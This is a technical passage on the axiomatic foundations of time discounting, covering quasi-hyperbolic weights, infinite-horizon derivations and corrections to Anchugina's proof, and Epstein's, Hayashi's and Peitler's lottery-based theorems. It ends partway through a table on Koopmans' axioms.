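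Under mixture independence, halving the chances of both rewards cannot change a person's choice, because it is the same as mixing each stream half and half with a stream that gives nothing. Every discounted expected utility function has this property, so lowering β or raising T does not remove it. Chakraborty instead lets the cautious estimate depend on risk and delay together, which gives up the simple separation between a utility for outcomes and a weight for dates.

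### How long the present lasts

In discrete time, β = 0.7 can mean that value drops at once when a reward is no longer immediate, or that it declines quickly throughout the first period. Direr (2020), in *Bringing present bias back to the present*, reserves the term "present bias" for the sudden drop. On this definition, a present-biased person prefers an outcome now to the same outcome after even the shortest delay. Hyperbolic discounting does not qualify, because its curve is steep near the present but has no jump. Direr classifies it as decreasing impatience, a label that would also fit early bias when T is greater than 2.

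Using quasi-hyperbolic weights in continuous time requires choosing between these readings. The most direct translation sets D = 1 at a delay of zero and D = βδ^τ at every delay τ above zero. β then has no effect on the initial ranking of consumption streams, because the value of a stream is an integral and a single instant contributes nothing to it. β would multiply the value of every stream and cancel out.

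Christopher Harris and Laibson avoid this by letting the present last for a random length of time. As *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) explains, the present gives way to the future at a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of its ending in the next moment is always the same. The person discounts at one constant rate throughout and multiplies everything that arrives after the change by β. If the hazard rate is k, the expected weight at delay τ is

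δ^τ[β + (1−β)e^(−kτ)].

This starts at 1 and declines smoothly towards βδ^τ. It does so faster when k is larger, and as k tends to infinity, the present shrinks to an instant.

Webb uses a fixed length λ instead, with weights that Dean and Julian Jamison had proposed:

- D(τ) = (β^(1/λ)δ)^τ for delays shorter than λ,
- D(τ) = βδ^τ for delays of λ or more.

For λ = 1, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the weight falls to about 0.82 after half a period and 0.665 after a full one. From then on it falls by 5% a period, so at whole periods it matches the discrete weights. Because the curve has a kink at λ but no jump, it does not show present bias in Direr's sense.

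Webb derives these weights from preferences at every date of choice, keeping time invariance and weakening time consistency. For any length of time t, the person must be time consistent about outcomes less than t away, about outcomes more than t away, or both. Given time invariance and a separable form, consistency within a range of delays requires a constant discount rate within that range. A person whose rate changed at two delays would be inconsistent on both sides of any t between them, so the axiom permits at most one change. Where the change occurs can then be inferred from the preferences, whereas Anchugina fixes T in advance, as do Montiel Olea and Strzalecki.

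A separate axiom restricts β to at most 1. Without it, Webb's model also allows future bias (β > 1), but βδ^λ must stay below 1 because the weights decline continuously from 1. This limit excludes someone who would rather have every good outcome a little later.

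## Extending the result to an infinite horizon

Most derivations of discounting deal with preferences over infinite streams. The five axioms that give a weighted sum over n periods are not enough for these streams, because the sum may have no finite value and part of a stream's value may not belong to any single period.

### Two problems with infinitely many periods

With equal weights, the utilities 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … both add up to infinity, so comparing totals does not rank the second stream above the first. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes this problem as a standard motive for discounting utility, because exponential weights keep the total finite as long as utility per period is bounded. With δ = 0.95, a constant utility of 1 has a discounted total of 1/(1−0.95) = 20. But if utility grows by 6% a period, each discounted term is 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 times the one before,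 and the total is infinite again.

The other problem arises even when all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let p_t be the chance of a good outcome in period t, and consider streams in which this chance approaches a limit as t grows. Suppose a person ranks these streams by the limit alone. This ranking is complete and transitive. It satisfies mixture independence and mixture continuity because the limit of a mixture is the mixture of the limits. It also satisfies monotonicity because a stream with at least as high a chance in every period has at least as high a limit.

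No weighted sum represents this ranking, because a change in one period never affects the limit, so every w(t) would have to be zero. The person would rather have nothing for a million periods and a 30% chance in every later period than a certain good outcome for a million periods and a 29% chance in every later period. One can extend the ranking to streams whose chances don't converge and keep mixture independence, but the extension has no explicit formula.

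The finite proof misses such preferences because it builds a stream by changing one period at a time, and any finite number of changes leaves infinitely many later periods unchanged.

Some theorists want the remote future to count in this way. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, requires that neither the present nor the future dictate the ranking. One way to meet this requirement is to add a discounted sum to a term that depends only on a stream's long-run behaviour. Neyman (2023), in *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, characterises a class of additive preferences over bounded streams that includes both patient and impatient ones. A discounting theorem therefore needs a further axiom to rule out any value placed on long-run behaviour alone.

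Theories of uncertainty have the same problem when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If probabilities have to add up only across finitely many events, each state can have probability zero while all of them together have probability one. Countable additivity excludes this by requiring probabilities to also add up across infinite sequences of non-overlapping events. In *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time* (2024), an axiom called monotone continuity implies countable additivity. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) has a version of this axiom for periods. Roughly, if a stream is better than some constant stream, it remains better after a change confined to sufficiently late periods.

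### The axioms for infinite streams

Anchugina fixes a reference outcome x0. A stream ends in x0 if it has the form (x_1, …, x_T, x0, x0, …) for some T. Several axioms apply only to these streams and to constant streams, which give the same outcome in every period.

| Axiom | Condition | Streams it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ≽ is complete and transitive | All streams |
| Non-triviality | a ≻ x0 ≻ b for some outcomes a and b | Constant streams |
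| Mixture independence | x ≽ y if and only if xλz ≽ yλz | x, y and z each end in x0 or are constant |
| Mixture continuity | {α : xαz ≽ y} and {α : y ≽ xαz} are closed | x and z each end in x0 or are constant; y is any stream |
| Monotonicity | If x_t ≽ y_t for every t, then x ≽ y | All streams |
| Convergence | A small change in one period outweighs a sufficiently remote future | All streams |

The convergence axiom applies to any stream x and any period k. An outcome counts as better or worse than x_k in period k if the person ranks it that way when x0 fills all the other periods.

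- If a is better than x_k in period k, replace x_k with a, and replace everything after period T with x0. For every sufficiently large T, the new stream is at least as good as x.
- If b is worse than x_k in period k, make the same replacements with b instead of a. For every sufficiently large T, x is at least as good as the new stream.

Suppose a person has δ = 0.95, u(x0) = 0 and a constant stream of utility 1, which has a discounted value of 20. Cutting the stream off after period T lowers this value by 20 × 0.95^T. An extra 0.1 of utility in period 1 makes up for this loss if T is at least 104, and an extra 0.01 does so if T is at least 149. Now suppose the person instead values a stream by its discounted sum plus the limit of its utilities. The cut then lowers the value by a further 1, however large T is, so an extra 0.1 is never enough. The axiom therefore excludes these preferences.

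Anchugina took the idea from Harvey's *Value Functions for Infinite-Period Planning* (1986). Fishburn had used a different axiom for the same purpose in 1982. Under Fishburn's axiom, if x is better than y, then for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, x with a late enough cut-off is at least as good as the mixture xλy. If x is worse than y, then x with a late enough cut-off is at most as good as the mixture. Suppose x is worth 10 and y is worth 6. The mixture is worth 9 when λ = 0.75 and 9.96 when λ = 0.99, so the value of x with later and later cut-offs can't stay a fixed amount below 10.

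Fishburn's axiom mixes arbitrary infinite streams, and his theorem needs mixture independence and mixture continuity for all of them. Anchugina's axiom changes only a single period, which lets her assume much less about mixtures. She also remarks that Fishburn's motivation for his axiom looks contrived for states of the world but very natural for periods.

Her theorem states that preferences satisfy the six axioms if and only if the person ranks all streams by

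U(x) = w(1)u(x_1) + w(2)u(x_2) + w(3)u(x_3) + …,

where u is mixture linear and not constant, no weight is negative, at least one is positive, and the sum converges for every stream. Uniqueness is the same as with finitely many periods. The statement needs a small correction, and so does the proof.

### The proof in five steps

The outline below follows the published proof, except that the first two steps use mixture independence only where the axiom provides it.

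Mixing two constant streams gives a constant stream, so the usual expected-utility argument yields a mixture-linear utility function u that ranks single outcomes, with u(x0) = 0. Non-triviality ensures that u takes both positive and negative values. By monotonicity, swapping an outcome for another with the same utility leaves a stream equally good, so the ranking of streams depends only on the utilities of their outcomes.

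A mixture of two streams that end in x0 also ends in x0, so the argument for finitely many periods applies to these streams. If a stream equals x0 in every period after T, its value has the linear form w(1)u(x_1) + … + w(T)u(x_T). The weights do not depend on T, because w(t) measures the effect of changing period t alone, with x0 in every other period. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative.

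**Convergence.** Let S_N be the sum of the first N terms for an arbitrary stream x. Choose a period k with positive weight, an outcome a slightly better than x_k and an outcome b slightly worse. Lotteries allow a and b to be so close that w(k)[u(a) − u(b)] is below any chosen ε. By the convergence axiom, for all large N and M,

(x with a in period k, cut off after N) ≽ x ≽ (x with b in period k, cut off after M).

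Both outer streams end in x0, so the linear form ranks them correctly. Therefore

S_N + w(k)[u(a) − u(x_k)] ≥ S_M − w(k)[u(x_k) − u(b)],

which means that S_M exceeds S_N by less than ε. As N and M can trade places, the two partial sums differ by less than ε. This holds for every ε, so the partial sums approach a limit.

The argument fails if x_k is the best or worst possible outcome in every period that matters, because a or b is then missing. One then mixes every outcome half and half with x0, which moves the outcomes away from the extremes and halves every partial sum. The halved sums converge by the argument above, so the original sums do too.

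**Representation of all streams.** Suppose x ≽ y. Let x′ be x improved slightly in one period and cut off late, and let y′ be y worsened slightly in one period and cut off late. By the convergence axiom, x′ ≽ x and y ≽ y′, so x′ ≽ y′. The linear form then gives U(x′) ≥ U(y′). Letting the cut-offs go to infinity and the alterations shrink to zero gives U(x) ≥ U(y).

It follows that U(x) > U(y) implies x ≻ y, since y ≽ x would have implied the opposite inequality. That leaves ties. The stream x lies between its improved and its worsened cut-off versions, which differ only in period k. By mixture continuity, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as x. This mixture ends in x0 and has the value U(x). One can find such a mixture for y as well. If U(x) = U(y), the two mixtures have equal values, so the person is indifferent between them and therefore between x and y. (Streams made up of best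 or worst outcomes again need separate treatment.)

The ranking of constant streams determines u up to scale and origin, and the comparison used for finitely many periods again determines the ratio of any two positive weights.

### Two corrections

The streams ending in x0 and the constant streams do not together form a mixture set, although the 2015 preprint and the published version both state that they do. Suppose x0 is a 50% chance of $100. One stream gives $100 for certain in period 1 and x0 in every later period, and another gives nothing in every period. Their half-and-half mixture gives a 50% chance of $100 in period 1 and a 25% chance of $100 in every later period, so it is not constant and does not end in x0.

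The published proof also goes beyond the axioms by applying the expected-utility theorem to the set of all infinite streams of utilities, as if mixture independence held for all of them.

One repair is to admit streams with any constant tail, (x_1, …, x_T, c, c, …), and to assume mixture independence and mixture continuity for this whole set. It is a mixture set, because any two of its members are both constant from some period on, and so is their mixture. With u(x0) = 0, the value of such a stream is

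w(1)u(x_1) + … + w(T)u(x_T) + R(T)u(c),

where R(T) is the joint weight of all periods after T. One can also count period T + 1 separately, so R(T) = w(T + 1) + R(T + 1). R(T) therefore never rises as T increases, and it approaches some limit R, which is zero or positive. A positive R would be weight on the infinitely remote tail.

The convergence axiom rules this out if some period k has positive weight. Suppose a constant stream has utility v > 0, below the highest possible utility. Raising the utility in period k by a small amount ε and cutting the stream off after T gains w(k)ε and loses R(T)v, which is at least Rv. For any ε > 0, the axiom requires the gain to be at least as large as the loss once T is large enough. Hence R = 0, and the weight of a constant tail is the sum of the weights of its periods.

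A simpler repair keeps the original axioms and treats constant streams and streams ending in x0 separately, as in the first two steps above. Each set is closed under mixing, and the proof never needs to mix streams from one set with streams from the other.

Both repairs assume that some period has positive weight, which Anchugina's six axioms do not guarantee. For example, suppose a person ranks streams of chances by the lowest level that the chance keeps returning to or approaching. For the stream 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, …, that level is 0.2. If a stream has a constant tail, the level is the chance in the tail, so mixture independence and mixture continuity hold where the axioms require them. The ranking is also complete, transitive, monotonic and non-trivial.

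The convergence axiom also holds, but only because it never applies. It concerns changes in one period that make a stream better or worse, and for this person there are none. The person satisfies all six axioms, yet every weight is zero, contrary to the theorem.

Strengthening non-triviality solves the problem. It is enough to assume that in some period one outcome is better than x0 and another is worse, when all other periods have x0. Anchugina's theorems on discounting already assume this for period 1 in the exponential case and for periods 1 to T in the semi-hyperbolic case, so this gap does not affect them.

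### Convergence replaces impatience

With infinitely many periods, stationarity can be stated by dropping a common first outcome, rather than moving it to the end, and bringing every later outcome forward by one period: (a, x_1, x_2, …) ≽ (a, y_1, y_2, …) if and only if (x_1, x_2, …) ≽ (y_1, y_2, …). Comparing weights as in the finite case gives w(t + 1) = δw(t) for some positive δ.

In the finite theorem, the impatience axiom makes δ less than 1. With an infinite horizon, the convergence axiom does this instead, because a constant stream of utility 1 has the value 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is finite only if δ < 1. To see how the axiom excludes δ = 1, suppose that δ = 1. If we raise the stream's utility in one period by 0.1 and cut the stream off after N periods, its value is N + 0.1. If we instead lower the utility by 0.1 and cut the stream off after M periods, its value is M − 0.1. The axiom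 requires that, for all large N and M, the original stream is no better than the first of these streams and no worse than the second. The second therefore can't have a higher value than the first, but it does when M = N + 1.

The same reasoning covers semi-hyperbolic weights. Stationarity from period T makes the weights from T onward a geometric series, w(T)(1 + δ + δ² + …), and the finitely many earlier weights cannot affect convergence. For example, with T = 3, β_1 = 0.8, β_2 = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, a constant utility of 1 is worth 1 + 0.76 + 0.65/0.05, or about 14.8.

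However, convergence does not limit β. Quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 1.2 and δ = 0.95 have a finite sum of 23.8, so the theorem still needs early bias to keep β at or below 1. The infinite-horizon version of early bias drops the outcome before the trade-off from both streams.

Even without stationarity, the weights must have a finite sum, since the person ranks constant streams. This rules out the hyperbolic weights 1/t, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but allows 1/t², which sums to about 1.64.

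Harvey's own theory allows 1/t. He wanted a model that gives the distant future far more importance than exponential discounting does, and his weights have the form 1/t^r for any positive r. These weights follow from the condition that a trade-off between two periods depends only on the ratio of their dates, so that periods 10 and 20 compare like periods 50 and 100. Harvey's *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning* (1986) restates the result behind this model. In that result, the sum represents preferences only on a set of streams where it converges. If r is at most 1, the only constant stream in this set is the one that gives the reference outcome forever. A person with these weights can compare changes to a baseline, but the sum cannot measure how much better a permanently higher standard of living would be.

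### Ranking every stream makes utility bounded

An unstated consequence of Anchugina's theorem is that u must be bounded if the person ranks every stream and infinitely many periods have positive weight. If u has no upper limit, a stream can have an outcome with utility at least 1/w(t) in each period with positive weight, and x0 in the others. Each period with positive weight then adds at least 1 to the sum, so the sum diverges. If u has no lower limit, a similar stream makes the sum fall without limit.

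For example, let u(x) = √x and δ = 0.95. A stream of payments that starts at $1 and grows by about 10.8% a period adds 1 unit of discounted utility every period. The convergence axiom rules out ranking this stream above all streams with a finite value. It requires the stream to be no better than a version with a slightly larger payment in period 1 and a late cut-off, and that version has a finite value.

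The restriction rules out no utility function if there is a best prize and a worst prize, since the expected utility of any lottery then lies between theirs. If the prizes are sums of money with no upper limit, it excludes linear, square-root and logarithmic utility, the forms economists use most readily. It still allows bounded functions such as 1 − e^(−x/1000).

Other well-known theorems have had the same unforeseen consequence. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that Fishburn found it in Savage's axioms for expected utility, and they show that it also affects Koopmans' derivation of exponential discounting. Koopmans assumed that the numbers representing the preferences fill an interval. If some streams had infinite discounted utility, they would rank above all the others and occupy its upper part.

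Slightly improving a stream with finite discounted utility in one period leaves its discounted utility finite, so the lower part of the interval has no highest point. Slightly worsening an infinitely valuable stream in one period leaves it infinitely valuable, so the upper part has no lowest point. An interval cannot split in two this way, so there are no infinitely valuable streams and u must be bounded.

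### Ranking fewer streams

Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid the restriction by not requiring the person to rank every stream. The domain must contain all streams that are constant from some period on, with any outcome in the tail. It may contain any other streams that meet two conditions:

- **Constant equivalence:** some constant stream is exactly as good as the stream in question.
- **Tail robustness:** if the stream is better than a constant stream of β, it remains better when β replaces everything after period T, for every sufficiently large T. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better". (Here β is an outcome, not the present-bias parameter.)

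The two conditions refer only to preferences. Given the theorem's other axioms, a stream satisfies both exactly when its discounted utility is finite. Admitting all streams with finite discounted utility by assumption would make the theorem circular, since the assumption would use the function that the theorem is supposed to derive from the axioms.

Suppose u(x) = x and δ = 0.95, and consider payments that start at $1 and grow by 2% a period. Their present value is 1/(1 − 0.969), or about $32.26, the same as a constant $1.61 a period. Someone who judged the stream to be as good as $2 a period would violate tail robustness. They would prefer it to $1.80 a period, which is worth $36. But if $1.80 a period replaced the tail after a late enough date, the new stream would be worth only a little over $32 and would no longer be better than $1.80 a period.

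Payments that grow by 6% have no finite present value for this person, so the domain must exclude them. With u(x) = √x, however, each term in the discounted sum is about 0.978 (0.95 × √1.06) times the previous one, so the same payments have a finite value. Which streams are admissible therefore depends on the person's utility function as well as their discount factor.

Tail robustness also excludes discount factors above 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues construct preferences with δ > 1 that satisfy all their other axioms on streams with constant tails. They give a constant stream of c the value u(c)/(1 − δ), the usual formula for the sum, although the sum diverges. Suppose δ = 2, and cake has utility 1 and bread 0. Cake for ever is then worth −1 and bread for ever 0, while cake for T days followed by bread is worth 2^T − 1. This person would choose cake over bread for any finite number of days,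 but prefers bread for ever to cake for ever.

Tail robustness fails because cake for ever is worse than bread for ever, yet cake followed by bread is better than bread for ever, no matter how late the switch. Monotonicity fails too. If every stream in the domain stays between two fixed outcomes, monotonicity can replace tail robustness. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) uses this to relate its axioms to those of Bleichrodt and colleagues.

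Anchugina's convergence axiom could also work on a smaller domain, since it only requires comparing each stream with streams that end in x0. The person would then rank only the streams that end in x0, the constant streams, and any others that satisfy the axiom. The proof would still work if u were unbounded above and below.

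## Deriving discounting from lotteries over whole streams

An older way to derive discounting uses a single lottery to select an entire stream. Expected utility over such lotteries does not by itself make utility separable across periods, so a theorist has to add conditions that do. Epstein published the main theorems of this kind for infinite streams.

### Epstein's first four assumptions

Consumption in each period is a number between 0 and some maximum. Let P and Q be lotteries over infinite streams, and let (c, P) mean consuming c for certain in period 1 and then receiving a stream drawn from P, starting in period 2.

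| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | x ≻ y for some sure streams x and y | The person is not indifferent between all sure streams |
| Stationarity | For some level k, (k, P) ≽ (k, Q) if and only if P ≽ Q | Delaying two lotteries by a period, with k filling the gap, leaves the preference unchanged |
| Future risks independent of the present | (c, P) ≽ (c, Q) if and only if (d, P) ≽ (d, Q), for all c and d | Present consumption does not affect how the person ranks future risks |
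| Expected utility | P ≽ Q if and only if the expected value of U is at least as high under P as under Q, for some continuous U | The person ranks lotteries by the expected value of an index defined on whole streams |

The third assumption applies in one direction only, since the ranking of present risks may still depend on what comes later. Continuity plays the same role here as the convergence axiom does for streams of lotteries. Two streams count as close if they are close in the early periods, so a change far enough in the future has almost no effect on U.

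### A discount factor that depends on past consumption

Epstein's first theorem is that preferences satisfy these assumptions if and only if the index has the form

U(x) = Σ_t v(x_t) exp(−Σ_(s<t) u(x_s)),

where the inner sum runs over the periods before t. Here v gives each period's contribution, while u, which is always positive, controls the discounting and is not the period utility. Writing δ(c) for e^(−u(c)), a number between 0 and 1, makes the pattern easier to see:

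U(x) = v(x_1) + δ(x_1)v(x_2) + δ(x_1)δ(x_2)v(x_3) + …

Each period's consumption determines the discount factor between that period and the next. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, credits a special case without risk to Hirofumi Uzawa and notes that economists have applied the model widely to small open economies.

The proof compares two ways of ranking lotteries over streams. A person can rank them as they stand, or with a sure c in front. By the second and third assumptions the two rankings are the same, so U(y) and U(c, y) are expected-utility indices for the same preferences. Such indices differ only in scale and origin, and the scale and origin may depend on c:

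U(c, y) = v(c) + δ(c)U(y), with δ(c) > 0.

Applying this equation again to U(y), and so on, produces the sum. Putting c in front of two streams n times multiplies the difference between their values by δ(c)^n. As n grows, the two streams differ only in the remote future, so by continuity the difference must shrink to zero, which requires δ(c) to be below 1.

For example, let consumption range from 0 to 1, with v(c) = c and δ(c) = 0.9 − 0.1c. Period 3 has a weight of 0.81 if consumption was 0 in both earlier periods, and 0.64 if it was 1 in both. Past consumption scales all later weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change how this person ranks future streams.

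Preferences determine δ(c) uniquely, but v can be changed in more ways than a period utility usually can without altering preferences. Adding a constant A to U adds A(1 − δ(c)) to v(c), an amount that depends on c. With A = −10, v(c) in the example becomes −1 at every level of consumption. More consumption is still better, but in this version only because it discounts the future −1s more heavily. Therefore v alone does not show how good a level of consumption is, but v(c)/(1 − δ(c)), the value of having that level in every period, ranks the levels correctly. In the example, this value rises from 0 to 5 in the original version and from −10 to −5 in the second.

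### Impatience without an impatience axiom

None of the four assumptions mentions a preference for having good things early, yet they imply one. If c in every period is better than d in every period, then (c, d, y) ≻ (d, c, y) for every continuation y. By the formula, the difference between the values of these two streams is

(1 − δ(c))(1 − δ(d)) [v(c)/(1 − δ(c)) − v(d)/(1 − δ(d))].

All three factors are positive. In the example, consuming 1 and then 0 beats the reverse order by 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1.

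The person is also impatient about lotteries. Suppose stream y is better than stream z, and a coin toss decides which one the person gets. If one of the two must start a period late, with some fixed c filling the first period, the person would rather delay z.

Koopmans and his co-authors, working with sure streams, established impatience only in some regions of the set of streams. Epstein considers whether his stronger result comes from his form of continuity, which makes the distant future insignificant, or from the presence of lotteries. He rules out the first explanation by proving a version of the theorem under weaker continuity, provided that U is bounded and that consumption in period 1 always matters. He concludes that the theorem is an "intriguing demonstration" of the common view that uncertainty contributes to impatience.

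For sure streams, stationarity only requires U(c, y) to increase with U(y), because only the order of the streams matters. Lotteries restrict the form of U further, requiring U(c, y) to be a linear function of U(y). Kochov shows that the same kind of discounting follows from stationarity even without expected utility. The derivation from lotteries applies equally to people whose future is certain, as long as they would rank lotteries as the axioms require. It does not show that making the future riskier makes anyone discount it more.

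### From variable to constant discounting

To get exponential discounting, Epstein adds a fifth assumption. It requires that (R, y) ≽ (S, y) if and only if (R, z) ≽ (S, z), for all lotteries R and S over consumption in periods 1 and 2 and all sure streams y and z that could follow. His second theorem is that, given the first four assumptions, the fifth holds if and only if δ(c) is a constant δ. The index is then v(x_1) + δv(x_2) + δ²v(x_3) + …, with δ between 0 and 1.

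The person in the example violates the fifth assumption. Let S give 0 in period 1 and 1 in period 2 for certain, and let R be a single coin toss that gives either 1 in both periods or 0 in both.

| What follows | Value of S | Value of R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in every later period | 0.9 | ½(1.8 + 0) = 0.9 |
| 1 in every later period | 4.5 | ½(5 + 4.05) = 4.525 |

The person is indifferent in the first case and prefers the coin toss in the second.

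Epstein's own proof relies on a theorem by Terence Gorman about overlapping groups of separable goods, but the recursive equation gives a shorter one. When y follows, the value of consuming c and then d is f + gU(y), where f = v(c) + δ(c)v(d) and g = δ(c)δ(d). Changing y must not change the ranking of lotteries over c and d, so the indices for different y may differ only in scale and origin. This leaves two possibilities:

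- g is constant, and therefore so is δ(c).
- f equals α + γg for some constants α and γ. Holding c fixed and varying d shows that v(d) = κ + γδ(d) for some constant κ. Substituting this back gives (κ + γ)δ(c) = α − κ for every c. Either δ(c) is again constant, or κ = −γ. In the second case every constant stream has the value −γ, and so does every other stream, contrary to sensitivity.

The assumption has to cover two periods, because a version for period 1 alone would not rule out the person in the example. That person's utility is U(c, y) = 0.9U(y) + c(1 − 0.1U(y)). Since U(y) is at most 5, the coefficient on c is always positive, so this person ranks lotteries over present consumption by their average, whatever consumption follows.

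The two theorems differ most visibly in what they allow about correlation. Let consumption be 1 or 0 in each of the first two periods and 0 from then on. The four possible streams (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are worth 1.8, 1, 0.9 and 0. A single toss that gives both periods the same result is worth 0.9, separate tosses 0.925, and a toss that gives them opposite results 0.95. The person likes the gamble less the more the good periods coincide. In general, if y follows, the sign of this attitude depends on

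U(c, c, y) + U(d, d, y) − U(c, d, y) − U(d, c, y) = [δ(c) − δ(d)] [U(c, y) − U(d, y)].

If c is the better outcome, this quantity is negative when higher consumption lowers the discount factor and positive when higher consumption raises it. When δ is constant, the quantity is zero for every c, d and y, which is correlation indifference.

Epstein assumes in his growth model that people with higher consumption are more impatient, which makes them averse to correlation. He admits that the opposite assumption seems just as reasonable beforehand, but he makes this one because the economy would otherwise often have several steady states, some of them unstable. In applications like this, correlation aversion follows from an assumption economists make for stability, so it is not evidence that people are averse to correlation.

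### Hayashi's route to quasi-hyperbolic weights

Hayashi built on this system in 2003, requiring stationarity only from period 2 onward. Anchugina lists the separability conditions that the two derivations need. Exponential discounting needs two:

- The ranking of risks in periods 1 and 2 does not depend on sure consumption in later periods.
- The ranking of risks from period 2 onward does not depend on sure consumption in period 1.

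Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs two more:

- The ranking of risks in periods 2 and 3 does not depend on sure consumption in period 1 or from period 4 onward.
- The ranking of risks from period 3 onward does not depend on sure consumption in periods 1 and 2.

The additional conditions are the first two conditions shifted one period later. With them, Epstein's second theorem applies to streams that start in period 2, so the person discounts exponentially from then on. Let V(y) be the discounted value of such a stream y. Because present consumption c does not affect the ranking of future risks, the index for the whole stream is a(c) + b(c)V(y). The condition on periods 1 and 2 then implies that b(c) is constant, by an argument like the one showing that δ is constant.

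This leaves a(c) + bV(y), where present consumption may still have its own utility function, as for the person who wants cake today and salad on every later day. If someone also ranks lotteries over present consumption the same way as lotteries over next period's consumption, a and v differ only in scale and origin, and the weights take the β-δ form.

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki report that Hayashi uses probability mixtures to calibrate β. A simple case shows why mixtures are suited to this. Suppose a person is indifferent between $90 in period 2 and $100 in period 3, so that u($90) = δu($100), with u(nothing) = 0. Move both payments one period earlier, and a person with present bias prefers the $90. Now reduce the chance of receiving the $90 until the person is indifferent again. At that chance p,

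p × u($90) = βδu($100), and therefore p = β.

If a 70% chance of $90 now is as good as $100 for certain next period, β is 0.7. We don't need to know u or δ.

The calculation depends on expected utility, which Montiel Olea and Strzalecki say most experimental evidence rejects. If a person attaches special value to certainty, a 70% chance of $90 is worth less than 70% of the utility of a sure $90. The chance that restores indifference is then above β, so the method understates present bias.

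### Starting from preferences that may vary with history

Peitler considers a person who lives for a fixed number of periods. After each possible history of outcomes, the person has a ranking of lotteries over the sequences still to come, and these rankings need not be related at the outset. Each ranking satisfies expected utility. The outcomes can be of any kind, and there need only be two of them, whereas Epstein assumes a continuous range of consumption.

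Constancy and time consistency, described earlier, connect the rankings. If the person cares about the order of outcomes in at least one case, the same u and δ then apply after every history.

The proof begins with the last two periods. By time consistency, the person ranks lotteries over the last outcome in the same way before and after receiving the first. By constancy, they rank lotteries over the first outcome as they will rank single outcomes in the final period. The value of getting a and then b is therefore linear in u(a) when b is fixed, and linear in u(b) when a is fixed. With the origin of u suitably chosen, it must have the form

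γu(a) + ηu(b) + κu(a)u(b).

The next step adds a third outcome, c, after a and b. Each condition then implies a coefficient for the product u(a)u(c) in the value of the whole sequence. Up to a common factor, one implies κη and the other κγ. These must be equal, so either κ = 0, which leaves a discounted sum with δ = η/γ, or γ = η, which makes the person indifferent to the order of outcomes.

The excluded case can be reasonable. Suppose the outcomes are levels of maintenance for a machine, which survives each period with a chance of 0.9 or 0.6 depending on the level, and the owner cares only about whether it survives to the end. The owner multiplies these chances, so the order does not matter, and both of Peitler's main conditions hold. Over two periods, a single coin toss that sets the same level for both gives a survival chance of ½(0.81 + 0.36) = 0.585, while one period at each level gives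 0.54, so the owner prefers the levels to be correlated. A condition that appears to concern only the timing of outcomes thus also rules out such attitudes to correlation.

In his 1970 book, Fishburn instead assumed correlation indifference directly for lotteries over finite sequences. Peitler finds that assumption hard to judge. Someone who enjoys each of two goods more when they have it repeatedly would violate it, because they would prefer a coin toss between "the first good twice" and "the second good twice" to a coin toss between the two mixed orders. Yet the assumption alone does not stop later preferences from depending on past consumption.

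Peitler's theorem allows any positive δ except 1, so a person may prefer good outcomes late. This limits what one can conclude from Epstein's finding about impatience. Both theories use lotteries over whole sequences, but impatience follows only when an infinite horizon is combined with a bounded index.

For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, Peitler keeps constancy and weakens time consistency to three conditions:

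- The person keeps to plans that leave the next period's outcome unchanged.
- The person is time consistent between the last two periods of life.
- If a plan agrees with the later choice after one current outcome, it also does so after any other, provided the later choice is the same.

The resulting theorem requires at least four periods. It allows any positive β, so excluding future bias would take a further axiom.

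### Counting the separability conditions

The number of conditions depends partly on how a theorist states stationarity. Epstein states it for one level of consumption, k. If it held for every level, present consumption could not affect the ranking of future risks, and he would need one condition instead of two. Montiel Olea and Strzalecki state it for all outcomes, so they need three conditions for quasi-hyperbolic weights, while Hayashi has four. A short list of assumptions can still be strong, since mixture independence alone implies that every group of periods is separable from the rest. The table counts only conditions that a theorist states separately for this purpose.

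| Route | Objects ranked | Weights | Separate conditions | What separates the periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchugina | Streams of lotteries | Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic | 0 | Mixture independence |
| Peitler | Lotteries over the remaining periods, after every history | Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic | 0 | Constancy with full or weakened time consistency |
| Fishburn | Lotteries over finite streams | Exponential | 1 | Correlation indifference |
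| Epstein | Lotteries over infinite streams | Exponential | 2 | Periods 1–2 from later ones; periods 2 onward from period 1 |
| Montiel Olea and Strzalecki | Sure infinite streams | Quasi-hyperbolic | 3 | The same two for sure outcomes; periods 2–3 from later ones |
| Hayashi | Lotteries over infinite streams | Quasi-hyperbolic | 4 | Epstein's two, and both again one period later |

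## Deriving discounting without given probabilities

When every outcome is certain, there are no lotteries to mix, so theorists usually measure utility by comparing changes in one period with changes in another.

Suppose a person ranks payments in two periods by √x_1 + 0.9√x_2, and an observer who doesn't know this formula wants to measure the utility of money in period 1. The observer picks a fixed loss in period 2, such as a drop from $100 to $25, and asks what increase in period 1 would make up for it. A period 1 payment of $0 must rise to $20.25, one of $20.25 must rise to $81, and one of $81 must rise to $182.25. The three increases offset the same loss, so they are equal steps in utility. Lotteries would lead to the same conclusion, since this person finds $20.25 for certain as good as an even chance of $81 or nothing.

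The method needs outcomes without gaps, so that an exact offset always exists. The fixed loss must also count for the same amount whatever happens in the other periods, which is why theories of sure streams rely on joint independence. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, if at least three periods matter, joint independence and continuity yield a sum of utility functions, one for each period. Joint independence is a strong assumption because it must hold for every group of periods, and ten periods form about a thousand groups. Koopmans' theory assumes far less, since stationarity extends independence from one pair of periods to all the others.

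### Koopmans' two axioms

Bleichrodt and colleagues reduce the intuitive part of Koopmans' theory to two conditions, in which a, b, c and d are outcomes and x and y are infinite streams.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
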